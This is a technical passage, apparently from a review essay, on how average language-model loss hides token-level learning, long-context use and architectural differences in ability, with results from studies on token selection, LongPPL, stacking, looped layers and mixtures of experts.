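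Lin and colleagues attribute the losses that stayed high mainly to inherently unpredictable text. They looked at tokens whose losses kept fluctuating and found that most came from messy passages containing gibberish, custom symbols, timetables or bibliographic references. Their explanation is plausible, but a small model's failure to predict a token does not prove that the token is unpredictable. For example, the times in a bus timetable are predictable if buses leave every twelve minutes, but a small model may fail to learn that pattern.

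A much larger study concentrates on when each token improves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each test token:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here a is the amount of training, σ is the standard S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, and ℓ_post is the token's final loss. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and τ is its midpoint, which they call the learning time. The drops had very similar shapes when lined up by their midpoints. The learning times followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Using one average drop and the list of learning times, they could reproduce how fast the overall loss fell. The same method worked when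 a stood for the size of the training set or of the model.

These results support the idea that a smooth average hides many local improvements. Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated a run with different seeds and found that the same tokens improved at about the same time, which partly answers the objection that a sudden drop in the Pythia curves might have been an accident of a single training run. However, an S-curve with adjustable steepness can fit a slow decline as well as a sudden one, so matching the average does not prove that every token improves abruptly. The researchers use the curve to locate the main drop and do not claim that learning follows it exactly.

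The team also used learning times to adjust the training data. Between steps 2,000 and 3,800, they trained a model more often on examples with many tokens due to be learned in that period. Its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This is good evidence that the timing is a real property of the tokens, but a drop in a token's loss need not correspond to a recognisable skill.

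### Comparison with a better model

Subtracting a better model's loss on the same tokens helps separate noise from missing skill. In the earlier example, writers complete the phrase "She poured the" with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives each drink a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats whichever comes next. A perfect reference model, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, has a loss of 0.357 nats on "tea" and 1.204 on "coffee". The first model's loss minus the reference model's, called the excess loss, is 0.336 nats for "tea" and −0.511 for "coffee". Weighted by how often each drink occurs, the excess loss averages 0.082 nats, which is the first model's reducible loss, because the subtraction removes the 0.611 nats due to real unpredictability.

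A single token's excess loss is not very informative, as the negative value for "coffee" shows, so the method needs averages over many similar tokens. The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference gave the drinks probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average excess would be only 0.061 nats, because the reference itself would have about 0.02 nats of reducible loss. An imperfect reference therefore gives a lower bound on the model's reducible loss, and a skill that both models lack doesn't show up at all. The bound fails if the reference has memorised the test text, because unpredictable tokens, such as a passer-by's surname, would then look predictable.

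Lin and colleagues used excess loss to choose which tokens to train on. Their reference model was a copy of the starting model trained further on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. They then trained TinyLlama on the mathematical web pages, but counted the loss only at the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss. Its average score on nine tests, nearly all mathematical, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 66.2% with 70% of tokens selected and 55.8% after ordinary training.

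Most of the gain for TinyLlama probably came from the high-quality text and not from ignoring noise. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the reference on the same web pages as the model, so it added no new material. On the six tests used in both experiments, ordinary training averaged 21.5%, selection with the web-page reference averaged 24.8% at best, and selection with the high-quality reference averaged 44.1%. The high-quality reference favoured tokens that resembled good solutions to mathematical problems, which is close to what the tests measure.

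Even so, the experiment shows that the average loss over all tokens can hide most of an improvement in ability. Selective training considerably raised the loss on the tokens it left out, so the model became worse at predicting part of the web pages while becoming better at mathematics. Lin and colleagues tested the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and suggest that very large models may learn to focus on useful tokens by themselves. Later work, including *ssToken* (2025), applies token selection to fine-tuning.

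### Rank and probability

A model's loss depends both on whether it prefers the right token to the alternatives and on how much probability it gives that token. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separated the two. For each token in a text, they counted how many other tokens the model considered more likely than the right one. Let p_e be the fraction of cases in which that number is e, and let Q_e be the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the right token in those cases. If C is the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e is Q_e divided by C, then

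loss = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e/q_e) − ln C

The first sum, the error-entropy, is low when the right token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is first. The second, self-alignment, is the KL divergence between how often the right token has each rank and the relative probabilities the model gives at those ranks. The quantity ln C measures confidence and grows as the model rules out more of the unlikely tokens.

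Yan and colleagues calculated these terms for 32 models on encyclopedia articles, web text and code. Of the three, only error-entropy reliably followed a power law as models grew. On Wikipedia, the power-law fit had an R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) of 0.86 for error-entropy, 0.84 for the loss, 0.36 for self-alignment and 0.02 for confidence. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in the smallest models and a smaller share in larger ones. The researchers conclude that scale mainly improves the ranking, and that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than expected because the other two terms don't shrink.

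A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that the fitted power laws have no constant for irreducible loss, and any curve that approaches a floor above zero will bend away from such a power law. The pattern also varies between model families, since self-alignment followed a power law fairly well in the Qwen models.

Error-entropy also differs from reducible loss. A perfect predictor of the tea and coffee sentence ranks "tea" first, so the right token comes first 70% of the time and second 30% of the time. Its error-entropy is 0.611 nats, all of it irreducible. A model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has the same ranking and therefore the same error-entropy, but it also has about 0.02 nats of reducible loss, all from self-alignment. The two are equally good for a program that always writes the most probable token. Some of the loss that remains near the floor may therefore be harmless in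 this way, though nobody has shown how much.

### Gaps between subjects and dialects

Tokens can also be grouped by the text they come from. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations per model. They fitted the ratio between a model's losses on two kinds of material to the formula γF^Δβ, where F is the amount of computation and γ sets the initial gap. The relative gap narrows as computation grows if the exponent Δβ is negative, and widens if it is positive.

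On MMLU, the gaps in loss between subjects narrowed. Over the range, the loss of models trained on the Nemotron collection fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions. For models trained on another collection, DCLM, the gap between the same subjects narrowed only from 21% to 12%.

Results differed for national varieties of English. The researchers measured loss on written samples from several countries and compared each with American English. With every tenfold increase in computation, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lankan English. Varieties from countries with more English speakers online at the time of the samples tended to do better, with a correlation of at least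 0.82 across ten countries. The shifts came from larger models, since giving a small model more text barely changed the gaps.

Some of the widening may come from the use of ratios. Suppose the loss on American text falls from 1.20 to 0.90 bits per byte and the loss on Nigerian text falls from 1.24 to 0.94. Both fall by the same amount, but the relative gap grows from about 3% to about 4%. If this took a hundredfold increase in computation, the gap grew by about half a percentage point per tenfold increase, which is well within the range that Held and colleagues measured. Different loss floors for the two kinds of text would also affect the ratio. Held and colleagues prefer ratios because a small absolute gap can mean a large difference in usefulness when the loss is already low, but this assumes part of what is in dispute here. Their measurements do show that progress on one kind of text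 does not reliably indicate progress on another.

### Uncertainty in a model's own reasoning

Similar charts exist for text that models write themselves, but they show the entropy of the model's prediction at each step instead of the loss, because a model's own chain of thought has no human text to compare it with. Entropy is low when the model gives one token most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over several. It depends only on the model's probabilities, whereas loss also depends on which token actually came next. If a model gives 99% to one token and 1% to another, the entropy is 0.056 nats, but the loss is 4.6 nats if the second token turns out to be correct.

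Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the open model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of its predictions at over a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. The most certain tokens were often word endings, fragments of code or parts of formulas. The most uncertain included "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the solution could change direction.

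The researchers then trained base models by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the steps in solutions that reach the right answer. One version learned from every token and another only from the 20% with the highest entropy. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematical problems:

| Base model | Learning from all tokens | Learning from the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
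| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results, so a minority of tokens appears to be enough for nearly all the benefit of this kind of training. The advantage over training on every token is less certain, because selective training also led to longer solutions. For the largest model, they averaged 7,227 tokens, compared with 5,849 after training on every token. The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak, because the Llama model that showed the same advantage scored poorly on AIME with either method.

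The experiment shows that a few choices can matter far more than others for solving a problem. Average loss gives every token the same weight, whether or not anything later depends on it. But the experiment doesn't show that a fifth of tokens account for the reducible loss on human text. A model can split its probability between "however" and "suppose" without making a mistake if both lead to a correct proof, and it can assign high probability to a wrong number.

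### Where the reducible loss lies

High-loss tokens account for most of the total loss, but not necessarily for most of the reducible loss. Some, such as a passer-by's surname, will stay unpredictable however much a model is trained. Many easy tokens could each have a little reducible loss that adds up. The studies of individual tokens show that tokens improve unevenly and that only a minority improve much at any one stage, at least in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. These studies don't estimate the lowest achievable loss for each token, so we can't use them to divide the remaining loss into names, facts, calculations and choices of wording.

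None of these studies covers the current frontier models, which have already made the easy gains. To learn more, a developer could run two successive base models on the same new text and list the tokens where their losses differ most. The irreducible loss is the same for both models, so it would cancel out. If most of a 0.02-nat fall in loss came from the results of calculations or the names of variables in code, it would imply a very different change in capability than the same fall spread over common words. The list would still omit tokens that neither model could predict.

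## How little distant context changes the average

Suppose a story of 50,000 tokens opens with someone hiding a letter inside a piano. Twenty later tokens depend on that fact, and nothing near them repeats it. A model that uses the opening gives each of these tokens a probability of 90%, and a model that doesn't gives them 10%. The difference is 2.2 nats at each token and 44 nats in total. Averaged over the whole story, this is 0.0009 nats per token, a third of the standard deviation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM experiment. But a reader would notice at once if the model had the characters fetch the letter from the cellar.

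The figures in this example are invented, but researchers can measure how much distant text helps a real model.

### Removing, shuffling and replacing text

The simplest method is to plot the average loss at each position in a document, such as the hundredth or thousandth token. Loss usually falls along the document because the model has more preceding text to use. However, the end of a document may also be easier or harder to predict for other reasons. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the same tokens twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part.

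Researchers can also keep the distant text but shuffle its words, or replace it with text from another document. If replacing it raises the loss and shuffling it doesn't, the model was using which words appeared but not their order. All these tests measure how much distant text helps a particular model. When the loss doesn't change, either the text contained nothing useful or the model failed to use it.

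A 2018 theorem by Sharan and colleagues, cited in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), gives a reason to expect a small average benefit from distant context. It applies if the past and future of a text share a limited amount of information. Suppose that everything before some point carries at most 200 nats of information about everything after it. The best predictor that starts at that point, without the earlier text, has an extra loss of at most 200 nats in total, or 0.05 nats per token over the next 4,000 tokens. A predictor that always has the previous 4,000 tokens sees at least as much text, so its average extra loss is also at most 0.05 nats per token.

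### From 200 tokens to 64,000

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, ran these tests on LSTMs, an older type of network than the Transformer. Cutting the context to the last 150 tokens on news articles, or the last 250 on Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only 1%, which is 0.01 nats of loss. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing it with other text raised the loss, so the models apparently used distant text as a rough guide to the topic. For words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back, deleting all the distant text raised perplexity by 12%, while deleting just those occurrences raised it by 2%.

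Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, tested the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens. On books published before 1919, its overall perplexity stopped improving beyond 2,000 tokens of context. Perplexity on rare tokens, which made up 9% of the sample, fell from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000, which lowers the average loss over all tokens by less than 0.002 nats. Predictions of tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens.

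Distant text could greatly affect the prediction of a single token. In one novel, the researchers changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens before the next chapter began. The loss on the number in the next heading rose by more than 10 nats.

The average stayed flat partly because the model made poor use of distant text. Sun and colleagues pasted a copy of the test passage into the earlier text. The model predicted the passage very well if the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but gained nothing from a copy more than 2,000 tokens back. They also had the model pick which of six passages came next in a book. It did no better than a simpler version that could attend only to nearby text, even though its loss on a standard test was 0.14 nats per word lower.

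Newer models gain from much longer contexts. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, measured three of them on six old books. They label the results as perplexities, but their formula gives average losses in nats:

| Tokens of context | Yi-6B | YaRN-7B | LongLoRA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.105 | 1.944 | 2.084 |
| 4,000 | 2.078 | 1.918 | 2.051 |
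| 16,000 | 2.037 | 1.880 | 2.001 |
| 64,000 | 2.015 | 1.859 | 1.976 |

Extending the context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss by 0.059 to 0.075 nats, slightly more than the 0.057-nat difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Hu and colleagues also dispute the idea that distant text helps only a few tokens. Each time they doubled the context, the loss fell on 40% to 55% of tokens and rose on another 35% to 46%. But they counted every change, however small, so most of these tokens may have hardly needed the extra text. The loss fell most on nouns and adjectives, and it fell more when the added text repeated the phrase a token belonged to.

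In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) plotted loss by position for four models on web pages. The loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, though on poems it seemed to level off. In a model they trained themselves, the loss with little context soon came close to its final value during training, while the loss with long context improved much more slowly. This fits Branwen's suggestion that the mistakes a model corrects last often involve something much earlier in the text, but the result comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters.

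Most tokens can be predicted from little context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a model could still confidently predict the right token. The last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases, even in government reports and book chapters. However, the researchers included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, so they left out any token that depended on distant text the model couldn't use.

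### Low loss without long-range ability

If distant text affects the average so little, a model could use it badly and still have a low loss. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found such a model. They measured models' loss on 50 books, then gave the models 3,200 lines that each named a person and that person's cat, and asked for one cat's name.

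| Model | Tokens of context | Loss on books (nats) | Correct cat names |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B | up to 76,000 | 1.878 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 1.935 | not tested |
| LongLoRA-7B | up to 76,000 | 2.002 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B | up to 76,000 | 2.069 | 38% |

YaRN had the lowest loss and found the fewest names. Llama 2, which can't take in more than about 4,000 tokens, had a lower loss than two of the models with 76,000. A low loss on long books therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can find a fact in a long text. But three long-context models are too few to establish that loss and long-range ability are unrelated, and Yi's loss isn't strictly comparable because Yi splits text into different tokens. *Giraffe* (2023) had reported a milder version of the problem. Perplexity rose sharply when a text was too long for a model to handle, but within the model's range it was less sensitive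 than a retrieval task to poor use of context.

### LongPPL

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, argue that loss is a good measure of long-range ability if it is averaged over the right tokens. They first used LongEval, a test in which a model has to report the number on a particular line of a long list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of Yi-6B fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity rose from 1.49 to 2.08 on the number, but only from 2.15 to 2.24 on the rest of the answer, which mostly repeats the question.

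Ordinary text doesn't come with its important tokens marked, so the researchers used a strong model, the evaluator, to find them. For each token x, the evaluator calculates two quantities:

long-short difference = ln P(x | all preceding text) − ln P(x | the last 4,096 tokens or so)

long-context likelihood = ln P(x | all preceding text)

A token is a key token if its long-short difference is above 2 and its long-context likelihood is above −2. This means the distant text must make the token at least 7.4 times more probable and bring its probability above 13.5%. The second condition excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full text. All 20 tokens about the letter in the piano would qualify, since these values are 2.2 and −0.1 for them. On LongEval, the two conditions separated the tokens of the number from the others with 98.2% accuracy.

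LongPPL is a model's perplexity on the key tokens alone:

LongPPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(x | all preceding text))

where the sum runs over the n key tokens and P now comes from the model under test. Fang and colleagues calculated it for nine models on 50 government reports and compared it with their scores on three long-context benchmarks. The table gives the correlations, which should be close to −1 if lower perplexity goes with higher scores.

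| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on repeated phrases | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL without the second condition | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Using a separate model as the evaluator matters more than which model it is. Llama-3.1-8B was about as good an evaluator as the much larger Qwen2-72B. But when each model picked its own key tokens, seven of the nine models had almost the same LongPPL, presumably because a model picks only tokens that it already predicts well.

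The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary perplexity because the four models with the highest perplexities all have larger vocabularies than the other five. Their tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict, which raises perplexity per token without making the model worse. Vocabulary doesn't explain everything, though, since among the other five, FILM-7B had the highest perplexity but the second-lowest LongPPL.

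A training experiment gives evidence of causation, not just correlation. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that distant text made easier to predict. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. The two versions had the same average score on six tests with shorter texts. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, likewise suspect that weighting all tokens equally in training is part of why models have difficulty with long texts.

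### Later tests of both measures

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) finds that ordinary perplexity generally correlates with long-context scores, except for methods that only approximate the attention calculation. It suggests that earlier studies missed this correlation because they lacked controls and used noisy data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes similar results for several ways of extending the context of one base model, Llama 2 7B.

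Average loss still predicted long-context scores poorly in a larger experiment with better controls. For *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same text with the same tokenizer, varying only details of their design. Scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss after further training on long texts accounted for only 6%. LongPPL closely tracked the scores. Design changes probably weaken the link between average loss and long-context scores because they also affect how well a model predicts from nearby text, which dominates the average. Different ways of extending one base model mainly change how it uses distant text.

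*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows one 1.2-billion-parameter model through about 100 billion tokens of long-text training. LongPPL fell along a predictable curve as the model's RULER score rose, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Key tokens are scarce, which limits LongPPL in practice. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found only 3,920 of them in 50 government reports, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than ten because they often gave unstable results. LongPPL also has no advantage over ordinary perplexity where distant text isn't needed. On short chains of thought, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and about 0.6 for LongPPL.

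### Is coherence nearly free?

A model can learn to use a single distant fact, like the hidden letter, with almost no fall in loss, but becoming coherent over long texts lowers the loss noticeably. Qiao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator, and 1.42% of the tokens they evaluated were key tokens. By definition, the loss on each key token rises by at least 2 nats without the distant text, so together they add at least 0.028 nats to the evaluator's average loss. The measurements on old books suggest an increase of about twice that when all tokens are counted.

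The difference between using distant text well and using it badly is much smaller. With the same evaluator, LongPPL in the experiment by Fang and colleagues ranged from 1.74 for Mixtral to 3.10 for a version of YaRN, a difference of 0.58 nats per key token. If 1.42% of tokens are key tokens, this changes the average loss by only 0.008 nats. A difference of that size might be detectable between two otherwise identical training runs, but between models of different designs it would be obscured by differences in how well they predict from nearby text.

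Key tokens are rare, but models don't necessarily predict them well. A LongPPL of 1.74 means that a model typically gives the right token a probability of 57%, and a LongPPL of 3.10 means 32%. More than 1.42% of tokens may also depend on distant text, because the evaluator can identify only those that it predicts reasonably well itself. LongPPL leaves out a remark in the last chapter if understanding it requires combining hints from the first ten and the evaluator can't do that. LongPPL's success on benchmarks that largely test finding and combining information in a given text is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can follow a plot, let alone write a long story without contradicting itself.

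## Models trained to the same loss that differ in ability

Released models such as Gopher and Chinchilla are poor evidence about whether loss determines ability, because they differ in too many ways at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers train two models on the same text with one thing changed, such as the arrangement of the layers, and check that the losses are equal. They then test both models on the same tasks. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the change must have affected ability in a way that the average loss doesn't reflect.

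When two models have the same average loss on a text, a model that predicts some tokens better than the other must predict others worse, but the difference at each of those other tokens can be very small. For example, one model's loss could be 2.94 nats lower at one token in 10,000, because of an ability the other model lacks, and about 0.0003 nats higher at every other token.

Two models rarely reach exactly the same loss, so some researchers save copies of each model during training and plot each copy's score against its loss. If one design's line lies above the other's, that design does better at the same loss.

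Scores are also noisy. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two 130-million-parameter models whose losses differed by 0.017. They averaged 41.7% and 42.0% on seven standard tasks, and each scored higher on some of them. Models of this size do little better than guessing on several of these tasks, so the similar scores may mean only that the tests were too hard to show a difference.

### The same design with different parameters

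Two networks of identical design can reach the same loss with different parameters. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated text from three sources with known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest achievable loss: a random grammar, a chain of hidden states, and an existing language model. Their models learned to fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one. The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to identify a hidden property of the sentence, such as part of its grammatical structure.

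For the random grammar, the lowest achievable loss was 3.196 nats. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on two tasks:

| What the classifier reads | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities of each token | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

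The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss but gave the worst results. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Depending on the source of the text, larger networks did 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by how flat the loss is around the trained parameters. If loss is the height of a landscape and the parameters are the coordinates, the points along a valley floor all have the same loss, but the valley's sides can be steep or gentle. They measured steepness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each training step uses a random batch of text, and because text is partly unpredictable, the parameters keep jittering even at the lowest achievable loss. They proved that, under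 certain conditions, this jitter gradually moves the parameters along the valley towards flatter places. On a third task, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had 19.3 and 50.2%.

A toy language of matching brackets suggests why a flatter solution might be more useful. A network can fill in a missing bracket by counting left and right brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods predict perfectly, but the researchers proved that the flattest solution uses counting and also works on strings where the brackets don't match.

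This experiment has limited bearing on what a base model can do when prompted. At the lowest achievable loss, all networks assign the same probabilities to text like their training data, so none can write such text better than another. They differ in how easily further training can make use of what they have learned. No language model has come close enough to that loss on real text for anyone to repeat the experiment there.

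Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, took up the idea with real text and models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining text comes from several sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own best parameters. A model can reach a given average loss close to all of these points or far from some of them. Near the best parameters for a new task, the model's loss on that task is

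loss ≈ lowest loss nearby + ½ × distance² × curvature

where distance is how far the model's parameters are from the best ones for the task, and curvature is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Liu's team studied curvature, and Chen and colleagues tried to reduce distance. Their optimiser takes several small trial steps, each on text from one source, and uses the total movement to decide the real step. This favours changes that help several sources at once.

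Their 3-billion-parameter model had nearly the same pretraining loss as one trained in the ordinary way, but its accuracy was 15% higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 8% higher on the harder MATH500 and 4% higher on HumanEval, a programming test. Its loss on text unlike its training mixture was also 0.012 lower, so a developer who measured that loss too would have seen part of the difference.

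The advantage may be smaller for models with more varied training data. In the paper's simplest case, the loss on a new task exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K, where a is the curvature, σ² measures how far apart the best parameters for different tasks are, and K is the number of sources. With many sources, this excess is small whichever optimiser the developer uses.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters that differ only in weight decay, a routine training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Models with lower loss tended to do better on later tasks, but some with similar losses performed differently, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best performance on those tasks.

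### Depth and repeated layers

A Transformer passes each token through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The number of layers limits how many successive steps the model can take before predicting the next token.

Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, trained models that grew deeper during training. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted a copy of the middle block until the model reached full depth. The finished model had the same size and design as an ordinary one and had read the same 500 billion tokens in the same order, with less computation. The table compares scores at three sizes, using the stacked model with the closest loss:

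| Model | Loss (nats) | Facts from memory | Questions about a given passage | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| 1B, stacked | 1.999 | 12.5% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| 2B, ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% |
| 2B, stacked | 1.929 | 15.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| 8B, ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| 8B, stacked | 1.844 | 21.8% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

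The losses differ by 0.003 nats, which is about one standard deviation between seeds in the OpenEuroLLM experiment and about as close to equal as an experiment on real text can get. The stacked models scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on word problems, while factual recall hardly changed. Their loss was slightly higher, so loss can't explain their advantage. A calculator did the arithmetic in the word problems, so the scores mostly reflect whether the model set up the right calculation.

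The word-problem scores are noisy, though. With an older stacking method that copies the last layers, one 1B model scored 23.5% at a loss of 2.045 and another scored 17.3% at a lower loss of 2.024. The stronger evidence is that all eight models with middle stacking beat the ordinary model of their size. On the harder GSM8K problems, the 8B stacked model's advantage was small in absolute terms but remained after fine-tuning. Without a calculator, the ordinary model scored 4.5% and the stacked model 5.5%, and after fine-tuning they scored 12.3% and 15.2%.

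Stacking leaves a model with blocks of layers that resemble one another, which led some of the same researchers to try using one block several times. For *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained such "looped" models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. An 8-layer block used three times does as much computation as 24 separate layers but has a third as many layer parameters. Looped models had higher losses than ordinary 24-layer models, so that comparison doesn't hold loss equal. But some looped models happened to match shallower ordinary ones. The table gives these pairs, with perplexities converted to nats, and ends with a third pair from a related experiment:

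| Model | Loss (nats) | Facts from memory | Given passage | Word problems | Tracing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, used once | 2.169 | 6.3% | 22.7% | 17.1% | 33.0% |
| 4 layers, used six times | 2.174 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 12 layers, used once | 2.099 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 layers, used three times | 2.103 | 8.5% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| 24 layers, ordinary | 2.001 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
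| 24 layers, similar blocks | 1.999 | 12.5% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 57.2% |

The last column comes from short artificial problems such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". In the first two pairs, the models have almost equal losses and recall facts about equally well, but the looped model is around 20 points better at tracing values. It also has fewer parameters than the ordinary model and does two or three times as much computation per token.

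In the third pair, both models have 24 separate layers, but the researchers trained one with an added penalty that made successive blocks of four layers similar. That model scored 7 points higher on word problems and nearly 10 points higher on tracing values, with almost no change in loss. This was the best of five settings. A model with blocks of six layers had exactly the same perplexity as the ordinary model and gained only 1.7 points on word problems, though it still gained 8.3 on tracing values. A weaker penalty made tracing worse.

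In an experiment that helps explain the pattern, researchers trained small networks to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A single layer applied once got essentially none of the 32-number sums right, while a single layer applied twelve times got 99.6% right. Addition requires repeating a short procedure many times, whereas remembering facts requires parameters to store them. Getting better at either lowers the loss on ordinary text, and the average loss can't be used to tell which one improved.

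*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) provides similar evidence about depth without repetition. A wide model with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256 were trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a significantly lower loss but did slightly worse on tasks.

Following a chain of values helps in reading a program or checking an argument, so the ability probably matters outside these tests. But a model can also take extra steps by writing more tokens in a chain of thought, which Saunshi and colleagues prove a looped model can simulate. Depth may therefore matter less for models that reason at length before answering than it did in these experiments.

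### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all of its parameters for every token.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, trained mixture-of-experts and dense models on about 65 billion tokens, one set on general text and the other on mathematics. Most of the mixtures had up to 64 experts, with two active per token. At the same perplexity, the mixtures consistently did better on questions about world knowledge, while the two kinds did about equally well on common-sense and mathematical reasoning. Much of the paper concerns the mixtures' weakness at reasoning, but that weakness appears in comparisons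 with dense models that have the same total number of parameters, not the same loss.

Two artificial tasks separate the abilities more clearly. In one, a model had to memorise a phone book during training and then recall numbers from it. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, a model had to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points it hadn't seen before. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

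The researchers also proved that, in a one-layer model, no number of experts can make up for too small a width on a simple path-finding problem. To memorise n random examples, a mixture-of-experts model of width m needs only about √(nm) active parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a dense model needs about n. With a million examples and a width of 100, the mixture needs about 10,000 active parameters and the dense model needs about a million.

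If mixture-of-experts models predict facts better at the same average loss, they must predict something else worse. The reasoning tests didn't show what, and these worse predictions may be spread over so many tokens that they make no practical difference. The comparison at equal perplexity also uses trends across models of several sizes, not exactly matched pairs. The general training text included practice questions for the knowledge tests, which could have favoured models that memorise well. The result still matters in practice, because many leading models use this design and people often ask them for facts.

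### Attention and its alternatives

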